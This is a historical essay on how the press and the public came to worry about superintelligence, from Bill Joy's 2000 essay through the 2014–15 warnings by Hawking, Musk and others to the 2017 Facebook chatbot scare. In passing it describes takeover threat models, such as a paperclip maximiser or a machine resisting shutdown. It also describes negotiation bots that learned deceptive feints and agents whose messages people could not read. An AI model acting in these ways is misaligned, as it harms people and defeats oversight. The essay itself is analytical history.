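Very little of this concerns superintelligence. Grey goo needs no intelligence, and a terrorist who releases a plague is misusing a technology, not losing control of a clever machine. Even Joy's robots are dangerous partly because they reproduce. He did cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's warning that species rarely survive meeting a superior competitor, and Joy's own forecast of computing power supports the claim that people can build a superintelligence. But he did not explain in any detail what goals such a machine would have, or why its makers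 would fail to give it the right ones. In the technical argument, those two points do most to explain why a powerful machine would be dangerous. Dixon, whose article was sympathetic, found the worry about robots "more far-out" than the rest because machine intelligence was progressing so feebly.

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that scientists and governments should agree to give up research that was too dangerous. He wanted scientists to refuse harmful work, and his model was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed nuclear arms control since 1957. He thought those meetings had begun about fifteen years too late. His greatest fear was an arms race, because "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it". Dixon noted that Joy offered little practical advice beyond this.

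### A lot of buzz

Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy about it. By October Joy was speaking in public at least once a week, according to Dixon, and people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The computer industry was less impressed, and on 5 April Wired's own news service ran the headline "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'".

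In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) thought that people listened because of who Joy was, and compared the reaction to the attention that the currency speculator George Soros had received for criticising capitalism. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, praised the journalist Virginia Postrel's rebuttal of Joy in a notice on its website, *Postrel responds to Bill Joy*, and predicted that she would not get "a tenth of the media coverage Joy has". These reactions are evidence that journalists and technologists were interested in Joy, but they are little guide to whether the public was frightened, or which of his three technologies it feared.

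### The replies

Kurzweil, a famous optimist, replied that he often defended Joy in debates against people who thought the dangers impossible. The two disagreed about how much research to give up. Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" limits, such as a rule against building devices that could copy themselves in the natural environment, or a design that made devices get their copying instructions from a secure central computer. But he thought that abandoning whole fields would be "economic suicide" and would drive the work underground, leaving it to terrorists.

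Kurzweil drew some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves, because defences had improved along with the viruses and the damage was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers. He admitted that computer viruses don't kill people, but argued that society would respond far more vigorously to something that did. That response would help only if people could recover from the first accident, and Joy feared accidents that would leave nobody to improve the defences.

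Kurzweil wrote only one short paragraph about robots smarter than people, asking who could count on them to stay friendly. He proposed detailed safeguards only for nanotechnology.

Max More (2000), in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, was harsher. More was a leader of the extropians, who had continued to discuss Vinge's idea on their mailing list in the 1990s. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy". He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect, and could hardly stop every company and hidden group in the world. He thought that enforcing relinquishment by coercion would create a "frightening dystopia". Vinge had made much the same point about laws in 1993, but drew a much bleaker conclusion.

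The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could judge a technology in advance. He pointed out that people still couldn't agree, after decades of driving, whether cars had been good for society on balance. His objection most relevant to superintelligence, according to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, was that faster chips and machines would not necessarily get smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". This exposed a gap in Joy's reasoning, which relied on a forecast of computing power.

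John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid agreed with Joy that there could be trouble ahead, but thought he had overlooked society's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial. They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours of Three Mile Island had slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified food had looked just as unstoppable a year before Joy's essay, but by 2000 its makers were facing boycotts.

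Brown and Duguid expanded the argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), citing earlier forecasts that had proved badly wrong. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer expected uranium to power family rockets and abolish social class. In 1974 experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was about 100. Brown and Duguid worried that gloom like Joy's could discourage society from acting by making disaster seem inescapable.

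Their argument about robots was weaker. They called worries about robotics "premature", partly because robots could not learn significantly, and they expected common sense to stay out of reach for a long time. They also listed natural language processing among the things that were always expected soon but never arrived. AI systems now learn and hold conversations, so that part of their argument no longer holds. The social part has held up better, though their examples support it more than Joy's would. A boycott can hurt a food company, but it does little against a germ that has escaped from a laboratory.

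### Why the worry stayed small

Joy's essay did not start a lasting public argument about superintelligence. He warned of several dangers, and nanotechnology drew much of the attention in the years that followed. In Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), for example, the threat is a swarm of tiny machines. Nerlich recalls that Kurzweil was "everywhere in the early 2000s", talking about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology.

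Kurzweil, the best-known promoter of superintelligence, told people to look forward to it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 people would have merged with them and become vastly more intelligent. He discussed the dangers, but the book mainly promised longer lives and greater powers. Kurzweil's name disappears from Nerlich's sample of British articles after 2007.

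From 2006 to 2012, Kurzweil and others spoke at the Singularity Summits to audiences already interested in the idea. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, organised the events. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was much more worried about the technology than Kurzweil was, so the summits both promoted it and warned about it.

The more technical warnings reached few other people. In 2003 Bostrom published a short paper on the ethics of advanced AI in a volume of conference proceedings. One of its examples is a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The example gave a reason, missing from Joy's account of robots, why a machine might destroy people without hating them or being told to.

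The paperclip machine eventually became the most familiar image of the technical argument. It can be explained in one sentence, and it involves an ordinary office object rather than a malicious machine like Skynet. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned it into a popular browser game, *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is the machine. Nerlich writes that the example "still haunts discussions today". But it's a poor guide to how modern AI might go wrong, because a reader can easily conclude that the danger comes from a badly worded order and that adding "stop at a thousand" would fix it. The example also sounds silly, which makes it memorable and easy to mock.

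Yudkowsky made the case at greater length in 2008, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book that Bostrom co-edited. He warned readers against imagining an AI as a person, with human feelings and roughly human limits. He wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people and still find a use for the atoms they are made of. Like Bostrom's paper, the chapter circulated mostly among people who already followed the subject.

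Meanwhile, newspapers had little alarming news about AI to report. In a 2008 article for Wired's fifteenth anniversary, Lucas Graves reported that none of Joy's three technologies had advanced far enough to make his scenario possible.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel study of AI's long-term effects. AAAI asked the panel to consider whether machines might match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about "loss of human control". The panel's brief listed Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity among the sources of those concerns. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. Its 25 members were established AI researchers and did not include any of the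 people most associated with the warnings, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Nineteen panel members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had paused some of their research and urgently needed rules, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing".

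Their interim report, dated August 2009, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. It also saw value in research on checking how complex systems would behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study its likelihood. Other parts of the report covered privacy, legal liability and criminals who might one day use AI to write better malware.

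The report is fairly weak evidence against the technical argument. It showed that a group of leading researchers was unpersuaded, which mattered because few outsiders could then judge the question. But it gave hardly any of the reasoning behind the "overall comfort" that the group wanted scientists to share. There was also some disagreement within the group. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines could out-think people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. According to *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009), McAllester expected that people would first converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later build a better version of itself, which would do the same again. Chatbots could converse easily with people within about fifteen years.

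The panel's chairs and six other members had presented its work on 15 July at *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), a public session at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena. Eleven days later, the New York Times ran a front-page article about the panel, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The reporter, John Markoff, wrote that the scientists largely discounted a centralised superintelligence and were concerned about jobs and criminal uses of AI, but the headline was nearly the opposite of the panel's main finding, and it appeared before the interim report. Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists and did not believe that a singularity would ever happen, thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

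Horvitz and Selman wrote that some panellists saw a growing sense of urgency among non-experts, and cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples. These examples are weak evidence of public alarm, especially as Kurzweil's message was mostly hopeful.

In his framing memo for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project he launched in 2014, Horvitz said the study grew out of the panel. Selman's view of the warnings changed more noticeably. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that in 2009 the panel had seen "no high urgency" for action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally learning to see.

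## The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Five years after the Asilomar panel suggested reassuring the public about superintelligence, some very famous people began warning them about it. On 1 May 2014 The Independent, a British newspaper, published an article on the dangers of AI whose headline began with the name of the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking wrote it with three other scientists: Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and two physicists at MIT, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek.

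They wrote it because *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film starring Johnny Depp, was in cinemas. They said it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that this could be "our worst mistake in history". They dealt briefly with autonomous weapons and lost jobs before turning to superintelligence. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and credited Good with seeing that such machines could repeatedly improve their own design. In the short term the effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They thought the world was doing too little to prepare, roughly as if aliens had said they would arrive in a few decades and people had just promised to leave the lights on. They named four non-profit institutes as exceptions. One was the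 Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark, though the author note did not mention it.

The article covers the first two steps of the technical argument, that people can build a superintelligence and that it may arrive fast, but leaves out the steps about goals. It raises the possibility of a machine "out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons that people could not understand, but does not explain why a machine would do these things.

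### A hard book with famous readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which supplied those missing steps, came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September. It begins with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant. One of them suggests working out how to tame an owl before bringing an egg home, but the others think finding an egg will be hard enough and go off to look for one.

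The rest of the book is much harder to read. The Daily Telegraph's reviewer called it hard going but worthwhile, and the Financial Times complained of "opaque language" while accepting that society should start thinking about how to give future machines good values. The Guardian's reviewer pointed out that even the most sophisticated machines of the day were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that predictions of machines overtaking people had already failed in the 1960s. He still thought it unwise to rule the possibility out. The Economist's reviewer found much of the book speculative, but concluded that introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth deserved hard thinking, "even if the prospect of actually doing so seems remote". Russell later quoted this sentence without its last clause to support the worry.

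These reviewers mostly thought the subject was worth studying and the danger was distant. The book reached number 17 on the New York Times list of science best-sellers for August. That was a good result for a philosopher publishing with a university press, but the book was still far from reaching a mass readership, and most people who heard of its argument heard it secondhand.

The most important of these was Elon Musk, head of the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. On 3 August 2014 he recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another message that day, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces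 both messages. According to The Christian Science Monitor, users shared or liked the comparison with nuclear weapons thousands of times.

Musk went further on 24 October, at an event for the centenary of MIT's aerospace department. Someone in the audience asked whether he planned to go into AI and whether it was close to being ready. According to the transcript in the Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk answered that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some national or international regulation. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who draws a pentagram, brings holy water and feels sure he can control the demon, which he said "doesn't work out".

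Time used Musk's demon image in the headline of its report (Kedmey, 2014). Live Science's headline turned his guess into a flat statement that AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" (*Elon Musk*, 2014). His suggestion of regulation was the only part of his answer that a government could have acted on, but it was less striking as a headline. The demon image was also misleading because it implied that the machines would want to do harm. The machines Bostrom described harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

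Hawking gave his best-known warning in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease, and the BBC had asked about his new speech system, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. Hawking said that such simple AI had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. He was describing an intelligence explosion, again without mentioning goals.

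BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". He did not know whether a machine cleverer than people would help, ignore or destroy them. An AFP report in Space Daily, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), compared Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* films.

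### The letter and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for about 70 people from 2 to 4 January 2015. It invited no reporters, so that researchers could speak freely. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had drafted the letter, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

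The Future of Life Institute's letter is mild. It describes steady progress in speech recognition, translation and self-driving cars, and raises the hope of ending disease and poverty. It recommends research into making AI "robust and beneficial", which it explains with a plain description of alignment: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction", "danger" or "risk", and the signatories did not propose to slow anything down.

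Superintelligence did come up in a longer paper attached to the letter. Most of it concerned nearer problems, including self-driving cars, weapons, privacy and the effect on jobs. It ended with questions Horvitz had raised about whether people might one day lose control of a superintelligence and what research could help.

More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by the first day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, the Cambridge centre that some tabloids had linked to the Terminator. When the AAAI's magazine printed the letter later that year, it had nearly 7,000 signatories. They included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, both chairs of the Asilomar panel, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and LeCun, who later co-wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, though he thought one-sided coverage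 of the dangers was damaging the field. Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people like Etzioni and people like Bostrom. He succeeded because the letter asked for so little, which is also why a signature is almost no guide to how worried the signatory was about superintelligence.

The letter came across rather differently in the news. The BBC's headline was *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, but the experts had asked for more research and had not promised to restrain any. The article itself correctly described the letter as being about making sure that AI benefits people, but it also included Hawking's warning from the month before, as if that explained what the letter was about.

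The technology site CNET headlined its article *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. The article, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, opened by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was decades away, and presented the signatories as already working to prevent the worst. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* had a similar tone. Some editors were more careful. AFP's headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), matched the letter well, and the story listed loss of control as one concern alongside weapons and liability for self-driving cars.

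On 15 January Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reports that Musk gave the letter as his reason, saying that "leading AI researchers" were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them. The Christian Science Monitor reported the gift under the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

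During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January, a user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints his answer. Gates expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he thought, their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned. The Week's *Bill Gates* pointed out that Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, had played down the danger only a few days earlier.

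Hawking, Musk and Gates had not independently reached the conclusion they shared in the newspapers by the end of January. Musk was recommending Bostrom's book, Gates said he agreed with Musk, and Hawking and Musk both advised the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. None of them offered new evidence or a new argument. Their fame adds little to the case that the idea is right, though it explains why the idea spread so widely in nine months.

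### The pushback

The angriest reply, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), appeared in the same week as the letter. It called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and accused journalists of lying to their readers. The BBC and CNET had relied on old remarks by Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher, and had not quoted anyone who worked on the letter.

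Selman, who had helped with the letter, told the magazine that the popular press always went for the extreme angle of AI taking over, and that this was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more interested in systems that reach a goal in unexpected ways, such as a mortgage company's program that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, also told the magazine she was alarmed that coverage had focused on superintelligence when the organisers had wanted to present AI researchers as responsible people.

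Selman also doubted an intelligence explosion on technical grounds, because more computing power often helps surprisingly little. In some problems each extra variable doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only about ten more variables. In Bostrom's terms, Selman expected recalcitrance to rise steeply. He thought there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or great mathematicians. Computers have since become very good at programming and mathematics, so those examples no longer support his view, but this does not settle how hard each further improvement will be.

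Popular Science was right about the headlines but went too far in treating superintelligence as something journalists had added to the story. The institute existed to reduce threats to human survival, and the paper attached to the letter openly raised the question of superintelligence. Musk announced his gift just after the article came out, and said in a video that civilisation would not recover from some of the possible outcomes. The article's writer then added a note admitting to having "underplayed" the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

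The article also asserted that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were a tiny minority. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell co-wrote in reply to Etzioni, cited a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. But "on balance bad" can mean much less than extinction, so the survey does not show how many were extremely concerned. Etzioni's own survey found that 67.5 per cent expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away. Russell was among them, which illustrates that people could be worried about superintelligence without thinking it was close.

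Nigel Shadbolt, an AI researcher at Oxford, thought machines could be dangerous without being very intelligent. Nerlich quotes his remark, from The Guardian of 22 January, that simple programs could be an existential risk if enough of them were running, just as Ebola and HIV do terrible damage without thinking. Joy had feared self-copying machines for much the same reason, but almost no one else in Nerlich's British sample shared Shadbolt's view.

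The line that sceptics repeated most came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (February 2015), he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He explained that people might have settled and overcrowded Mars in a few hundred years, but nobody could do anything useful about that yet. At a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, he said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

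Ng thought human-level AI was far away. A program that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel texts in existence and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of that amount. He concluded that human learning worked very differently and that AI would need new ideas. He worried much more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

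Ng's remarks about software turning evil and becoming conscious miss the argument, because a machine that calculates pi would not need malice or consciousness to resist being switched off. His point about timing is stronger, since work on a distant machine may be wasted if nobody knows what it will look like. But that depends on how distant the machine is, and Ng suggested hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. His main example of what machines could not do was translation, and AI translation improved enormously within the following decade. His view was also not the only one in the industry, or even at Baidu. Splinter's article noted that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. In March 2015 Gates told Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, that he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book.

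Russell had been asking about the consequences of success for twenty years. In a 2015 interview, *Stuart Russell on the Future of A.I*, he recalled that the first edition of his textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?", because people in the field did not seem to be thinking about it. He answered Ng most fully in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, but companies were spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without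 considering what people would breathe.

Russell's asteroid comparison is a good answer to the claim that a distant danger can always wait. But Ng had complained that he did not know how to work productively on a machine nobody could yet describe, while astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know what they must deflect. Russell's reply therefore works only if useful research was possible in 2015, as the letter's signatories had said.

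Russell also responded to the complaint that the worry came from outsiders, pointing out that Turing, Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had all raised concerns. He was most surprised by a 2016 report that described superhuman robots as not "probably even possible". The report came from the One Hundred Year Study, which grew out of the Asilomar panel, and Russell noted that it gave no evidence for this claim. He suspected that some researchers had started to deny their field's own ambitions because they felt under attack. If he was right, the alarming coverage had made it harder to get a calm technical answer from specialists.

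### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) gives the best measurement of how the press covered AI before and during these warnings. Ethan Fast, of Stanford University, and Horvitz, who had commissioned the Asilomar panel, collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million. From these they extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

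Three paid workers, recruited online, read each paragraph and rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, each on a five-point scale. They also had a list of hopes and fears, and ticked any they found in the paragraph. One of the fears was loss of control, with Skynet as an example. The workers agreed on relevance 97 per cent of the time, but on optimism or pessimism only 70 per cent.

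Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds became more common after 2009. In recent years, the share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control was more than three times what it was in the 1980s. Fears about jobs and about machines without ethics also grew, as did hopes for AI in medicine. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

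Coverage began to rise more than four years before Hawking's article, so the celebrities who gave warnings in 2014 joined a trend that was already under way. Fast and Horvitz were unsure what caused the rise, but they noted that advances in machine learning and the front-page article about the Asilomar panel had come shortly before it.

Although the share tripled, the researchers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. That is an average of fewer than eight a year, though there were more towards the end. With so few mentions, a handful of articles could noticeably change the figure for a single year.

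Some of the 231 are probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers had ticked it. They tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, by checking the ticked paragraphs themselves, and found that 81 per cent of the labels were right. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. They chose one vote because they had so little data. If the error rate was similar for loss of control, more than 40 of the 231 mentions were false. The test covered only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked, so it could not reveal cases that all three had overlooked.

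The labels also record that a fear appears in an article, no matter who holds it. One of the paper's examples of a paragraph about losing control comes from the 2009 report on the Asilomar panel, but most of the panel's members did not expect a loss of control.

The New York Times is only one newspaper, and its readers are unusually educated. To see whether the trend went further, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share about losing control rose there as well. In a check of 100 posts, the program's precision was 80 per cent. This is some evidence that the idea was spreading among people who discussed AI online, though they may well have been reading the same news. Neither source measures how many Americans had thought about superintelligence or worried about it.

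### Money, a laboratory and some phrases

Joy's essay had led to much discussion but few institutions, whereas the warnings of 2014 and 2015 were followed by research funding. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Most of the money came from Musk's gift, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. About £1 million went to the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge.

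The winning projects Kumar describes are closer to the letter than to the headlines. Three teams would study how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, and others would work on machines that explain their decisions or on human control of weapons. Only one example mentions superintelligent systems. *Terminator Genisys* opened that week, and Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Russell told Danny Fortson that he had later refused interviews unless the journalist promised not to illustrate them with a Terminator.

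In December 2015 Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others announced OpenAI, a $1 billion non-profit laboratory. The Financial Times, quoted by Nerlich, reported that Musk and Thiel were worried about AI and that the laboratory would share its findings with everyone, for the benefit of "humanity as a whole". Sam Altman, another founder, had written that year that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had read on the risks. Joy had wanted worried scientists to give up dangerous research, but OpenAI's founders concluded that worried people should do the research themselves. Publishing the results might stop a few companies or governments from keeping AI to themselves, but it would do little to solve the problem of how to control it.

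Journalists also repeated phrases from the warnings. Musk's name appeared more often in the British press from 2015, according to Nerlich, who quotes The Times and The Guardian repeating his phrase "biggest existential threat". A Financial Times columnist recalled Musk's remark and wrote, "Boy, can the demon play Go," after DeepMind produced a program in 2017 that taught itself the board game.

The phrases blurred some distinctions. In the summer of 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 others signed a separate letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. This letter was about what armies would do with machines they control, but it shared some signatories with the January letter and came only months later. Even Nerlich's survey dates the weapons letter to the start of the year, where the January letter belongs.

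The technical vocabulary spread much more slowly. Russell was already talking in 2015 about keeping machines aligned with human values, but Nerlich, who studies how the public talks about science, wrote in June 2023 that she had heard of "alignment" only in connection with car tyres until she started work on the survey.

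## Three alarms the technical record did not support, 2017 to 2023

The celebrities of 2014 and 2015 warned about machines that nobody had built yet. Between 2017 and 2023, three news stories seemed to show existing machines escaping human control, but none was evidence that this was happening. Chatbots at Facebook had reportedly invented a language, a chatbot at Google reportedly feared being switched off, and an American military drone had reportedly killed its operator in a simulation. The drone story did resemble a problem that researchers take seriously.

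### Musk against Zuckerberg

A public quarrel between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, helped the first story to spread. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". He complained that people would not know how to react until they "see robots going down the street killing people", according to ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI*. On 23 July, while answering viewers' questions in a live broadcast, Zuckerberg said that he didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called this "pretty irresponsible" (Rappler, 2017). Two days later Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed AI with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited".

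Neither man argued his case in much depth in this exchange, but Musk had made a better argument elsewhere. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, recalls Musk's example from a Werner Herzog documentary. An investment fund tells an AI to maximise the value of its portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms makers and starts a war. This is much closer to the technical argument than Musk's 2014 talk of a demon, because the machine does harm as a means to an ordinary goal. Vanian described the example as AI "used unethically", which makes it sound like misuse, though the fund wanted only a good return.

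### Facebook's negotiating bots

Within a week of Musk's reply, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* opened with Musk's remark about Zuckerberg and said Facebook had reportedly acted because "things got out of hand". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the wilder coverage. The Sun had asked "Are machines taking over?", and the Australian channel Seven News had called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

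The research had been public since June. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) described bots that bargained over a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and could not see the other's. If they failed to agree, both scored nothing. The researchers first trained a bot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made it fluent but too willing to compromise. They then had it practise against another bot and adjusted it to make it more likely to use words that had led to high scores.

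The odd language came from this second stage, in which the score depended only on the deal and did not reward good English. When the researchers adjusted both bots at once, the bots drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore left one bot unchanged, still imitating people, and adjusted only the other. After every four adjustments for a better score, they also trained the learning bot on the human dialogues again. Facebook's blog post about the research, *Deal or no deal?*, explained both measures.

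The "shutdown" was this change to the training. Lewis told Fast Company that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", and The Independent reported that the researchers had not panicked. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language*, but its article acknowledged that the bots' conversation read like "a strange malfunction". Lewis and colleagues mentioned in their review of earlier work that other researchers had let agents invent languages on purpose.

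Another result in the paper was more relevant to the technical argument. The bots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it later. In one dialogue a bot asked for four books that it valued at nothing, then let the other side have them and took the two hats that gave it all 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, which makes it a small example of training that produces behaviour its designers did not ask for, though people also bargain this way. Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* had reported the deceit calmly when the paper came out.

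Corrections came quickly. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, criticised the coverage on Facebook on 31 July, and The Register published its correction the next day. But the company issued no statement, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017). The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) accused outlets of exploiting the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg to get attention for misleading articles. The timing fits that explanation, since the same research had caused no alarm in June.

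The story kept circulating after it was corrected. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) found social media posts that presented it as new four years later. In September 2026 the Spanish site Qué! published *Bob y Alice* (2026) under a headline that put "switched off" in quotation marks but still described the two bots as a danger to humanity today. According to the article's own summary, the AI had done nothing extraordinary.

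Five days earlier, Euronews had run a similar headline about a different study, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). The AI laboratory Emergence had let agents from several developers interact for days in simulated societies. With some models, people could not reliably understand about 55 per cent of the messages, according to InternetUA's *"Мова", якої люди не розуміють* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the study. Nobody had told the agents to invent a language, and the examples read more like office jargon than an attempt at secrecy. One group of agents used "ledger remembers" nearly 5,000 times as a reminder that past actions would count in later assessments. Still, messages that people can't read make it harder to supervise agents by reading what they write to each other. Facebook's researchers had met a minor form of this problem in 2017 and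 fixed it.

### Google's LaMDA

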